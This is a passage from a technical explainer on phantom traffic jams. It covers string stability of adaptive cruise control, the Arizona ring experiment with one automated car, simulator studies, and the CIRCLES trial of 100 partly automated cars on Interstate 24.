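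Someone might hope that a cleverer controller could escape. In 2004, Peter Seiler, Aniruddha Pant and Karl Hedrick proved that none can, as long as the cars are identical, respond in proportion to what they measure, and watch only the car ahead. In such a line, each car's spacing error is the previous car's error multiplied by the same function $H(i\omega)$. For very slow ripples $H$ equals 1, since the follower must end up exactly where the car ahead dictates. Engines and brakes set a car's acceleration, and position follows from acceleration only after adding up over time twice. For systems of this kind, the theory of feedback control gives

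$$\int_0^\infty \ln|H(i\omega)|\,\frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \ge 0.$$

No car can copy very fast oscillations, so at high frequencies $|H|$ is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The integral cannot be negative, so the logarithm must be positive at some other frequencies, where $|H|$ exceeds 1 and ripples grow. Better tuning can change which frequencies these are, but it cannot eliminate them.

Other results support this conclusion. *Assessing Strong String Stability of Constant Spacing Policy under Speed Limit Fluctuations* (2018) shows that no controller of the type it considers can keep a line of cars at a fixed spacing through a sudden drop in speed. According to *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges* (2022), cars that hold a fixed distance this way on a ring become unstable if there are enough of them.

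### Longer gaps and lost capacity

A longer time gap is one way to restore stability, but it reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. In the worked example at 108 km/h, with cars five metres long and a ten-metre gap at rest, a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. At the stable gap of 2.3 seconds it carries about 1,280, nearly 30% fewer. The stable gap is also just above the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in the international standard for ACC, as cited in the review *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025).

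In steady traffic in the Hungarian tests, only the short time-gap setting matched human drivers' flow of roughly 2,000 cars an hour. But after a large slowdown, it lost so much flow that it carried no more traffic than the medium setting. The long setting lost almost nothing but carried the least traffic throughout. A short gap gives extra capacity only until something disturbs the line. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggest a rule setting a minimum time gap for ACC, long enough to keep the line stable.

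Adaptive cruise control may avoid part of this drawback by responding to several vehicles ahead. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using only the car's own sensors. The 2004 proof does not apply to this design because it covers only cars that respond to one vehicle.

### Radio links

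The other way out is cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in which cars also receive data by radio. A radar has to wait until braking has changed the other car's speed, whereas a radio message can report the braking itself. Suppose each car adds to the earlier rule a share $\theta$ of the acceleration that the car ahead reports. Repeating the derivation, with no radio delay, gives

$$k_1T^2 + 2k_2T \ge 2(1 - \theta).$$

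With the same gap, the unstable example becomes stable once $\theta$ reaches 0.48. Even a 0.6-second gap would be stable with $\theta$ at 0.85. At a fixed distance, where $T$ is zero, the car would have to copy the acceleration of the car ahead perfectly, and even then a disturbance would stay the same size. This is why fixed-distance designs usually have the first car broadcast to the whole line.

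In 2014, Vicente Milanés and Steven Shladover tested four cars that could run either production ACC or a version that also used radio communication. Ciuffo and colleagues report that the production ACC could not keep several cars in a row stable even when the lead car's speed varied only mildly. With radio, according to Korbmacher and colleagues, the same line of cars was string stable. An earlier test that they review shortened the time gap to 0.6 seconds, from the 1.1 to 2.2 seconds typical of ACC. Another study they cite compared different communication ranges and found that receiving data only from the car directly ahead provided most of what a line of cars needs to improve substantially on ACC.

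Even cars that communicate by radio can follow too closely to keep disturbances from growing. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulated a line of vehicles on an aggressive driving cycle and found that disturbances grew at a 0.2-second gap but not above about 0.4 seconds. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) tested fixed distances with two real cars. Their accelerations differed most during gear changes, which the controller's model left out and which happened at different times in each car. Two cars are too few to show whether a disturbance would grow down a line.

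The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) estimates that a lane could carry at most about 4,000 cars an hour if every car had cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), which links cars by radio, and that ACC would make no meaningful difference. But the radio link works only if both cars have the equipment. If one car in ten has it and the cars mix at random, only one equipped car in ten will be behind another. Korbmacher and colleagues consider it uncertain whether CACC will be widely used in the near future.

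### Stable cars at a merge

Kerner, who developed three-phase theory, argues that string stability is the wrong target. In simulations published in 2018, he found that string-stable cars with a fixed time gap could trigger a traffic breakdown at a bottleneck, and that even one such car among human drivers could do so.

The objection concerns merging cars. String stability determines whether a slowdown shrinks as it passes down a line of cars, but merging cars keep causing new slowdowns. In the stable version of the worked example, with a 2.3-second gap, a car travelling at 90 km/h keeps a gap of about 67 metres. If another car merges into the middle of it, the follower's gap is about 36 metres too short, and the rule calls for braking at 7 metres per second squared. Real systems limit their braking to far less, but they still slow down to restore the gap. A human driver may accept the shorter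 gap for a while and match the new car's speed. Kerner proposes that automated cars do the same, holding no fixed gap within a certain range.

His results depend on his own model of human drivers, which supporters of other theories dispute, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that model. Any system that keeps a long gap will brake for cars that enter it, and more cars enter a longer gap. Lengthening the gap to reduce instability can therefore add disturbances exactly where traffic is closest to breaking down.

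### Who pays for an unstable setting

Manufacturers have reasons to sell unstable systems. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to a preference for comfort, since smooth responses are slow. When Zhou and colleagues made the controller respond more strongly by doubling one of its settings in their 2021 simulations, the line of cars became more stable, but the car's speed wavered during steady driving. Drivers may also like a short gap because it deters others from cutting in.

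Ciuffo and colleagues note that regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature under the driver's supervision, so a manufacturer can sell it without showing how it affects traffic. They recommend that future rules require string stability for ACC and for any more advanced automated system.

The buyer of an unstable car hardly notices the instability, because braking 12% or even 23% harder than the car ahead feels normal. It mainly affects people further back. In the Hungarian runs on the flat track at the short following-distance setting, the last car used 35% to 71% more energy at the wheels than the lead car. With long gaps, the followers' average energy use was within about 9% of the lead car's. In several runs, a driver or the automatic emergency brake intervened to prevent a possible crash.

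This fits Varga's description of non-cooperative adaptation better than the ring experiment did. The car serves its own passengers, and its control rule includes nothing about the drivers behind. This can happen without the designers intending any harm, and an owner who wanted to help could only choose a longer gap and accept that other cars would move into it. On the hilly Hungarian course, setting one or two cars in the middle of a line to the longest gap, with the rest at the shortest, was enough to reduce the loss of flow markedly.

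## One automated car among twenty human drivers

In Hungary, a line of cruise-control cars lost less flow when one or two of them kept a long gap, and on the Japanese ring one slow driver cleared a jam for a while. The American researchers Stern, Cui and colleagues had meanwhile tested how much a single car can do when it drives this way on purpose. In three runs, they put one automated car among 20 or 21 human drivers on a ring. Their paper, *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, came out in 2017 and appeared in a transport journal in 2018.

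The track was a single lane 260 metres around, slightly longer than the original Japanese one because American cars are bigger. With 21 cars averaging five metres long, the average gap was a little over seven metres, or about one second at 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). The drivers were University of Arizona employees. Stern and colleagues told them to drive as if in rush hour, without tailgating, and to "put an emphasis on catching up" if a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves and any calming would be due to the one automated car.

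The automated car could switch between manual and automatic control of its speed, and a trained driver steered it throughout. It ran half a car's width outside the others to leave room for emergency manoeuvres. In each run, everyone drove by hand until a wave formed. The researchers let the unsteady traffic continue for at least 45 seconds and then changed how the automated car drove.

### Two ways to ignore a wave

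The first controller, FollowerStopper, drives at a set speed $U$ unless the gap $s$ gets too short. It uses three thresholds, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and commands the speed

$$v_{cmd} = \begin{cases} 0 & s \le s_1 \\ v_a\,\dfrac{s-s_1}{s_2-s_1} & s_1 < s \le s_2 \\ v_a + (U-v_a)\,\dfrac{s-s_2}{s_3-s_2} & s_2 < s \le s_3 \\ U & s > s_3 \end{cases}$$

where $v_a$ is the speed of the car ahead, capped at $U$. When the gap is steady or growing, the thresholds are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres. They rise with the square of the closing speed, and at a closing speed of 3 metres per second they are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres.

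If $U$ is 7.5 metres per second and the car ahead slows to 6, the thresholds are about 5.3, 6.4 and 8.3 metres while the automated car is still driving at 7.5. The commanded speed is then 7.5 metres per second at a gap of 10 metres, 6.7 at a gap of 7.3 metres, and 4 at a gap of 6 metres.

An adaptive cruise control system speeds up when its gap gets longer than the setting, but FollowerStopper has no set gap to restore. When the car ahead accelerates out of a jam, the automated car lets the gap grow, which gives it extra room when the car ahead brakes for the next jam. A driver behind the automated car sees it move at a nearly constant speed.

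$U$ is difficult to choose because it has to match the average speed of the traffic. Stern and colleagues' second controller estimates that average from the car's own speed over the last 38 seconds, about the time of one lap. They call this controller a proportional-integral controller with saturation, meaning that it corrects for present and accumulated error and changes its behaviour at very short and very long gaps. It adds a catching-up allowance to the 38-second average. This allowance is zero for gaps up to 7 metres and rises evenly to 1 metre per second at 30 metres. At very short gaps the car copies the speed of the car ahead.

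### Three runs

FollowerStopper controlled the car in run A. In run B a trained driver, one of the researchers, controlled it by hand, using a speedometer. Run C used the second controller and had 22 cars. The table compares the period after the wave appeared with the best period under control. The spread of speeds is the standard deviation over all cars, and flow is in cars per hour.

| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained driver | C: own average speed |
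|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 to 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 to 1.74 (−54.7%) |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 to 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 to 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Hard braking (per car per km) | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Flow | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

The number of cars on the ring was fixed, so flow changed in proportion to average speed. The cars in run A drove 14.1% faster once the wave was gone.

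The best period of run A lasted only 55 seconds, about one and a half laps. It was one of five periods in which the researchers tried different set speeds.

| Run A | Seconds | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, manual driving | 47 | 3.31 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Set speed 6.5 m/s | 96 | 1.69 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 70 | 0.67 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 55 | 0.64 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
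| 8.0 m/s | 68 | 1.56 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| 7.5 m/s again | 48 | 1.14 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
| Manual driving | 104 | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

Raising the automated car's target speed from 7.5 to 8.0 metres per second, an increase of less than 2 km/h, brought the wave back. The new target was faster than the traffic could go, so the car kept catching up with the one ahead and having to slow down, as the human drivers did. Returning to 7.5 damped the wave again, though less completely than the first time. When the driver took over for the rest of the run, the wave reappeared, and the same thing happened at the end of run B. The human drivers had not changed how they drove, so the wave stayed damped only while the automated car was controlling its speed.

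In the last row, flow was surprisingly at its highest after the controller had gone off, even though a wave was growing. The spread of speeds was still less than half that of the first wave, so the run probably ended before the new wave reduced flow much. Traffic on the Japanese ring was also fastest shortly before it jammed. In run C, flow was 2,160 cars an hour before the first strong wave and averaged 1,711 under the controller. All the percentages compare controlled traffic with a jam. Compared with the opening period of each run, before any wave appeared, the best controlled periods of A and B were still smoother and faster, but that of C was slightly less smooth and much slower.

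The comparison with C also makes A look better than it should, because C's figures cover its whole 195-second control period, including the time needed to clear the first wave, while A's figures leave that time out. Over all 337 seconds of control in A, including the period when the target speed was deliberately set too high at 8.0 metres per second, the spread of speeds was about 60% lower than during the wave and the flow about 5% higher.

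### Why one car was enough

On a ring, every disturbance reaches the automated car once per lap. Suppose each of 20 human drivers makes a ripple 5% larger. After all 20, it is 2.65 times its original size, so it shrinks over the full lap if the automated car transmits less than 38% of it. FollowerStopper transmits almost none of it while its gap is long enough. With 100 human drivers, the ripple would grow 130-fold, and the automated car would have to transmit less than 1% of it. Mathematicians have proved for one standard model that a single controlled car can stabilise a ring of any size, but the time this takes and the disturbances it can handle depend on the number of cars.

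Stern and colleagues say that one automated car in about 20 mimics a long freeway on which fewer than 5% of vehicles are automated. That would be accurate if the automated cars were evenly spaced. If they are scattered at random, about one in seven of the stretches between them will contain 40 or more human drivers, giving a wave at least twice as far to grow. Drivers on a real freeway can also change lanes.

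### Is the automated car a central controller?

Varga objected that the automated car in this experiment forced its speed on the other cars and so acted as a kind of central controller. If so, the experiment is not evidence that independent cars can avoid jams.

This is partly true of runs A and B, though the central element was a person outside the ring. In A the researchers chose the set speed from what they observed of the traffic and adjusted it during the run. In B an observer worked out the average speed of the previous lap and told the driver what speed to aim for. In both runs the target came from someone who could see the whole road, and what happened at 8.0 metres per second shows how much depended on getting it right.

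Run C had no observer. The automated car used on-board measurements of its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. Varga defines adaptation as centralised when only one actor senses and acts, so run C, with 22 such actors, was not centralised. The wave disappeared, and the car also damped a second wave that formed while the controller was running. When runs A and C are compared on a similar basis, removing the observer seems to have reduced smoothness only slightly and flow by perhaps 7%.

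Flow may have fallen because the car takes its target speed from its own recent speed. After a slow minute it keeps aiming low, and only the catching-up allowance raises its target. At a gap of 18 metres, that allowance is about half a metre per second. Stern and colleagues attribute the less perfect result to the lack of outside information, which is much the same explanation.

The automated car dictated the speed of everyone behind it, which Varga could still cite as central control. But any car on a single lane can do that, and the slow driver on the Japanese ring had the same power without being a traffic authority. A car can also hold others back but can't make them go faster. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023), a review by one of the ring researchers, describes this kind of intervention as parsimonious, meaning that it acts on few agents and uses little information, which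 seems a better description than "central".

Run C shows decentralised control working, in one run of a little over three minutes. However, some knowledge of the whole ring went into the car before it started, because the 38-second averaging window is the time one lap takes and the researchers set the other constants in simulations with a model fitted to human drivers. A motorway has no lap to average over. Run C also doesn't contradict Varga, because his argument is about cars that serve only themselves and the designers built this one to calm the traffic for everybody. It suggests that a car designed with others in mind may need neither a radio link nor a supervisor.

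### What the car gives up

A car needs a large gap to hold a steady speed behind one that keeps stopping. If the speed of the car ahead swings between 2 and 11 metres per second every 20 seconds, the gap varies by nearly 30 metres. At 6.5 metres per second, that is more than four seconds of travel, so passengers arrive a few seconds later. The car needs this gap only while the wave lasts, and Stern and colleagues note that FollowerStopper left no large gap after the traffic had settled.

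On a ring, other drivers also can't move into the gap. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that on a road with several lanes, a large gap may invite lane changes that undo some of the benefit, and they call for tests there. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test, a 2022 highway trial in Tennessee in which a single automated vehicle in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed.

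If every car kept a long gap, the road would carry fewer cars. In *Emergent Cooperative Driving Strategies for Stop-and-Go Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) found an arrangement that avoids this, in which one car keeps a very large gap and the others follow closely. They trained simulated cars by trial and error on a 220-metre ring, rewarding each for staying near a desired speed and a desired distance and penalising it for getting dangerously close. The cars learned to drive differently even though they all ran the same program.

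Their explanation uses a simplified rule in which a car responds to its gap and its own speed but not to the speed of the car ahead. This is the cruise-control rule of the previous section with $k_2$ set to zero. For identical cars the stability condition there becomes $k_1T^2 \ge 2$. On a ring of $N$ cars with different time gaps $T_n$ and the same $k_1$, the condition applies to the sum:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} T_n^2 \ge \frac{2N}{k_1}.$$

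Average speed, however, depends on the plain sum of the time gaps, and a smaller sum means faster traffic. If twenty cars each keep a one-second gap, the gaps and their squares both add up to 20. If one car keeps a four-second gap and the other nineteen keep 0.84 seconds, the gaps still add up to 20, but their squares add up to 29.5. Unequal gaps therefore make traffic more stable without using more road.

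They tried those gaps in a standard car-following model, starting from a jam. With equal gaps, a stop-and-go wave persisted and the average speed was 3.66 metres per second. With one long gap, the traffic smoothed out and averaged 4.06 metres per second, about 11% more. The scheme requires the buffer car to resist closing its gap, and the other cars to follow closely instead of leaving long gaps too. The model doesn't cover who would volunteer to be the buffer. That depends on incentives, which also matter when selfish and cooperative vehicles share a road.

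A car that slows down on an open road to reduce the flow of traffic into a jam ahead can also cause a new jam behind it. *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios* (2019) describes how the slowing creates a disturbance that unstable traffic can amplify. Suzuki, Tokumitsu and Nishi (2025), in *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles*, propose adding other vehicles that do not amplify disturbances.

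### Later rings, mostly simulated

*Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) repeated the switching test in simulation. A wave grew for 300 seconds among cars subject to small random jolts, and a controller in one car then removed it in about 100 seconds. The wave came back when the researchers switched the controller off.

In a Dutch study, *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov, 2022), 24 participants each drove a simulator car on a ring with 20 simulated cars, beginning in a jam. Each person drove for eight minutes in three ways: by hand, with FollowerStopper controlling the pedals, and with an accelerator that grew stiffer when FollowerStopper would have released it. Nine of the 24 failed to clear the jam by hand, and two failed with the stiffening pedal. The fully automated car cleared it every time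 and was the only one to raise the flow.

Fifteen of the 24 people cleared the jam without help. This is hard to reconcile with *The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022), which compares control methods in simulation and starts from the view that waves on a ring do not go away by themselves. Part of the reason is that Koerten and colleagues counted a jam as cleared once no car was standing still, which is a lenient test. Their simulated drivers also kept more comfortable gaps. Traffic in the simulator never averaged more than 4 metres per second, compared with about 7.5 in Arizona. Koerten and colleagues attribute the difference to Stern's drivers being told to follow more closely than people normally would. Those instructions made the effect of one automated car easy to see, but they may also have made the jams worse than in ordinary traffic.

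The simulator had no observer to pick the set speed, so FollowerStopper used the speed limit of 7 metres per second. This was far above the traffic's actual speed, but it still cleared the jam. In Arizona, a setting only slightly too high had let the wave return. Perhaps the simulated drivers were more stable than the real ones, in which case a car that avoided overreacting would have been enough.

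At the end of the automated and assisted sessions, Koerten and colleagues made the sensor fail without warning, so that it reported a gap of 1,000 metres. The automated car sped up, and 5 of the 24 participants hit the car ahead. With the stiffening pedal, people were still driving, and the gap never came close to zero. Jiang, Astolfi and Parisini (2021) had earlier simulated a different way of sharing control, in which the car acts on the average of the driver's and the controller's inputs. This damped waves for every type of driver they simulated, but Koerten and colleagues point out that a driver who brakes hard in such a car might get only half the braking.

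In a later German simulator study, *Traffic jam dissipation capability of human drivers*, Reinhard, Baumgart and colleagues (2026) asked thirty drivers and several automated controllers to clear a jam on a single-lane ring. The controllers succeeded more consistently and kept the average speed fairly high while the jam lasted. People used very different strategies, some of which worked and some of which made the jam worse. But the controllers took about as long as the average human driver to settle the traffic. Run B in Arizona had also shown that a person can reduce a jam, when a driver with a speedometer and a good target speed removed about half the wave.

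The work continues at the same institute, Fraunhofer ITWM in Kaiserslautern, where Benjamin Seibold, one of the Arizona researchers, is a guest. idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), a September press release, states in its headline that one vehicle is enough to calm traffic, but its text limits this to "certain conditions". The current simulator studies look at how human driving, automation and traffic flow interact.

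One of those conditions is probably that the wave already exists and has to pass the car. Preventing jams altogether is harder. Calculations in *Destroying Phantom Jams with Connectivity and Automation* show that connected automated cars can remove the metastable range, in which a single driver's braking can turn smooth flow into a jam, but only if they make up a large enough share of the traffic.

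## One hundred automated cars on a Tennessee highway

Some of the Arizona researchers later tried the idea on a four-lane interstate in the morning rush hour. From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to damp stop-and-go waves, in a trial it named the MegaVanderTest. Four universities ran it with engineers from Nissan, Toyota and General Motors. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the project's goal as improving the energy efficiency of freeway traffic by at least 10%.

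### The cars, the drivers and the morning routine

Each car had a person at the wheel, and the automation controlled only its speed. Press statements, including Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, describe the fleet as 100 Nissan Rogues, but *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the Nissan Rogue, the Cadillac XT5 and the Toyota RAV4. According to Roads & Bridges' *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams*, 150 people drove a total of 2,500 hours that week.

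*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes the drivers' routine. Drivers arrived at 5:30 a.m., and the first cars left at 6:00 so that most would be on the highway by 7:30. They drove west towards Nashville with the automation on, turned round, drove back east and started again. Each driver kept to an assigned lane, and nobody used the leftmost lane, which is for high-occupancy vehicles.

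The team split the 100 cars between two overlapping routes to avoid causing a jam. If all of them had driven the same loop, they would have added about 176 cars an hour to the traffic lights at each end. At one end, only about 355 cars an hour normally made the left turn that the test cars would have made, and the extra queue might have spilled back onto the highway.

The automated cars were a small share of the traffic. On a 42-minute loop, 100 cars make about 143 westbound trips an hour. If each of the three lanes carried 2,000 cars an hour, that would be 2.4% of the traffic in those lanes. Hayat and colleagues expected 1% to 3%, or 30 to 100 human drivers for each automated car. The abstract of *CIRCLES*, the project's final report to the US Department of Energy, gives a local share of "upwards of 2%". The share on the Arizona ring was nearly 5%.

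The researchers measured the effect on other traffic with the I-24 cameras that Ji and colleagues later used to count waves. The 276 cameras, mounted on 40 poles, cover less than half of the 14.5 km test stretch.

### A planner on a server and a controller in each car

The control system has two layers. A central program, the Speed Planner, estimates traffic conditions along the whole stretch and sends target speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. In each car, a controller sets the acceleration and braking, using the target speed and data from the car's own sensors. The cars do not communicate with one another.

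The Speed Planner has two sources of data. The traffic data company INRIX gives an average speed for each half-mile or so of road once a minute, but the figure combines all lanes and arrives about three minutes late. Waves on this road move upstream at about 12 mph, so in three minutes a wave travels 0.6 miles, more than the length of a typical segment. The trial cars report their own speed and position every second, almost without delay, but only for the places where they are.

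The planner first corrects the INRIX data for the delay and fills in the gaps between segments. It then smooths the resulting speeds along the road. For example, suppose five neighbouring stretches have speeds of 50, 50, 20, 50 and 50 mph, with free traffic on either side. Averaging each stretch with its two neighbours, and counting the stretch itself twice, gives 50, 42.5, 35, 42.5 and 50 mph. A car approaching the slow stretch then gets a target below its current speed, so it slows down early and lets a gap open. The planner was also meant to limit the density of cars arriving at a bottleneck so that more of them could get through. The project page *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* compares the automated cars to border collies managing a flock of sheep.

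A target of 35 mph is useless to a car stuck in a 20 mph jam, so the controller in the car has the final decision. Hayat and colleagues' version calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. One moves the car towards its target speed. Another responds to braking ahead with the gentlest deceleration that would still avoid a collision if the car in front kept braking at the same rate until it stopped. The third keeps the car below a safe speed, from which it could still stop if the car in front braked as hard as it can:

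$$v_{safe} = \sqrt{2b\left(s - s_0 + \frac{v_a^2}{2b_a}\right)}$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $s_0$ a reserve distance, $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead, and $b$ and $b_a$ the maximum braking rates of the following car and the car ahead. With a 30-metre gap, a 5-metre reserve, a car ahead at 10 metres per second and a maximum braking rate of 6 metres per second squared for both cars, the safe speed is 20 metres per second. That is twice the speed of the car ahead, so the following car has plenty of room to ignore small changes in that speed.

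The team's control over a car depended on its make. In the RAV4s, the program could command acceleration directly. In the Rogues and Cadillacs, it could only change the speed and gap settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control (ACC). Lee and colleagues designed the system to let them swap controllers between days, using data from the previous morning to choose the next one. This was practical for a team with one week on the road, but it makes the week harder to analyse as a single experiment.

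### Training a controller on recorded drives

The team trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in a simulation and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that controls the car's acceleration.

The training simulation used speeds recorded by a car driving in real I-24 traffic, because simulating the whole highway would have been slow and difficult to match to reality. The first car in a single lane repeats one of these recordings. The automated car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the automated car, using a driving rule that makes waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). Training used 50-second pieces of four recordings that contained many waves.

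The program's inputs are the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives the Speed Planner's target speed for the car's current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and a kilometre further on. Once a second during training, it sets an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. Two fixed rules can override it. The car brakes fully if a collision could be less than six seconds away, and speeds up if the gap is longer than both 120 metres and the distance the car covers in six seconds.

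Its score at each step is

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,g - 0.005\,\frac{s}{v},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the average rate of fuel use of the automated car and the 24 cars behind it, and $a$ is its acceleration. The term $g$ is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages long time gaps, and applies only when the gap is over 10 metres and the speed over 1 metre per second. Without these two terms, the program could save fuel simply by stopping or falling far behind.

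The automated car's own fuel makes up one twenty-fifth of $\bar{E}$. The rest is fuel used by the drivers behind, whom Varga's non-cooperative cars would ignore. A controller that saves its own car's fuel by making those drivers use more would score badly.

The learned controller that ran in the trial worked through the factory ACC. It combines one program for low speeds with another for high speeds. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) tested it in simulation with 4% automated cars, about twice the share in the trial, and with two versions of the Speed Planner. The table compares their results with traffic made up entirely of simulated human drivers. Its percentages are calculated from the miles per gallon, flows and speeds they report.

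| Simulated traffic | Fuel used | Flow | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving waves | −17.5% to −23.0% | +1.7% to +2.7% | −2.1% to −2.3% |
| Bottleneck | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Free flow | Almost unchanged | About +1.5% | Under +0.5% |

There are two programs because, as the free-flow row shows, the low-speed program alone would have driven at about 50 mph instead of 72 in free-flowing traffic, cutting fuel use by about 25%. A fuel saving therefore shows that a controller has smoothed traffic only if travel time stays about the same.

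### What one car did to a wave

Hayat and colleagues measured how one of the hundred cars affected real traffic. The car, a RAV4 running the rule-based controller with the three accelerations, was in lane 3, the second from the right, on the morning of 16 November. The researchers followed it through one wave and used the cameras to compare the cars ahead of it with those behind.

Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the automated car and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind it, a drop of 52%. The figures for the Arizona ring are standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. By that measure the drop was 31%, from about 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second, compared with 81% in the best period on the ring. For part of the wave, the automated car and the cars behind it held a steady speed while the cars in front stopped and started. Then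 the automated car caught up with the slowest part of the queue and had to slow down.

The calming effect faded with distance. The table shows the change in speed variance for all cars up to a given distance behind the automated car, compared with the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead.

| Distance behind | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
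| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,200 m | −11% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind the automated car. If cars in dense traffic are 25 metres apart and 2% of them, or one in 50, are automated, a lane has one automated car every 1,250 metres. The effect of each would then run out about halfway to the next. This problem did not appear on the ring because the wave came back to the automated car on every lap.

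Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) suggested that one car could influence up to 20 others, which is close to the 24 cars in this estimate. However, the university published that figure before the consortium had analysed the data.

### Choosing a baseline

Traffic varies so much from day to day that comparing the trial week with an ordinary week would show little. Ji and colleagues estimated how much fuel perfect smoothing would save on this road, and their estimates varied sevenfold between days. A 10% improvement could therefore come from the automated cars, the weather, a crash further ahead or a quiet morning. The trial had only a handful of mornings, with changing controllers, which is too few to average out these differences.

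Hayat and colleagues avoided the problem by tracing the wave's edge as it moved upstream, to compare cars in the same wave ahead of and behind the automated car. They also showed lane 1 as a reference, since it had no automated car, and there the oscillations continued through the whole region. They left out lane 2 because the automated car might have affected it.

This is a better baseline than another day, but it has weaknesses. Waves grow and shrink on their own as they move upstream, so the cars behind might have driven differently anyway. Lane 1 is the high-occupancy lane, where different vehicles drive. The size of the effect also depends on which cars ahead are used for comparison. For the 400 metres behind the car, the reduction is 52% compared with the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 70% compared with those within 200 metres. The largest uncertainty is how typical the result is,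 because it comes from one car and one wave.

For the whole fleet, Ameli and colleagues say only that preliminary analyses "suggest a measurable impact" on highway traffic. The abstract of the final report mentions the aim of cutting fuel use considerably but gives no figure for the saving. The fuel percentages above are simulated, as is the saving of about 11% that Jang and colleagues report from an earlier test with four cars. On the road, cameras record motion but not fuel use, so researchers have to calculate the fuel use of other people's cars from their speeds, using models of typical vehicles.

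### Cut-ins, slow traffic and lost signals

Lichtlé and colleagues used a lane-changing model based on I-24 data to simulate drivers cutting into the long gaps that automated cars leave to smooth traffic. With 4% of cars automated, the waves shrank less when other drivers could cut in, but the flow was higher because the cars that cut in used road that the automated cars had left empty.

On the road, the automation could also switch off when another car cut in closely or the car ahead braked hard. It could be engaged only above 20 mph, so in slow traffic it sometimes could not come back on. The driver of the RAV4 then followed the controller's commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger seat who watched them on a computer.

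Several times during the experiment, the front radar lost the car ahead, which can happen on curves and hills or when the gap is too long. Assuming an open road would make the automated car speed up dangerously. But if it assumes the other car is still where it was last detected, it can get stuck driving slowly, because it underestimates the speed of traffic and falls too far back for the radar to find the car ahead and correct the error. Hayat and colleagues dealt with this by gradually increasing the remembered gap until the automated car sped up and the radar found the other car again.

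### Speed-limit signs and jam-absorbing cars

The Speed Planner does much the same job as variable speed limits, which lower the limit on overhead signs, but it sends its targets to a few cars instead of showing them to everyone. A paper by He and colleagues compares variable speed limits with jam-absorption driving, in which a single car slows down early and speeds up again as the jam ahead clears.

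Speed-limit signs reach all drivers but need a gantry roughly every 500 to 1,000 metres. In a field test on 14 kilometres of the Dutch A12 motorway (published in 2010), an algorithm called SPECIALIST cleared some waves by lowering the limit. In other cases the lower limit set off new waves upstream, and the algorithm often responded to the wrong kind of jam. SPECIALIST relies on the loss of flow at the front of a wave, so it suits an isolated wave with free traffic on both sides. On I-24, waves usually follow one another closely. Other researchers have since run speed limits set by a learned algorithm on the same highway, and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes using the cameras to judge how well the signs warned drivers of slowdowns ahead.

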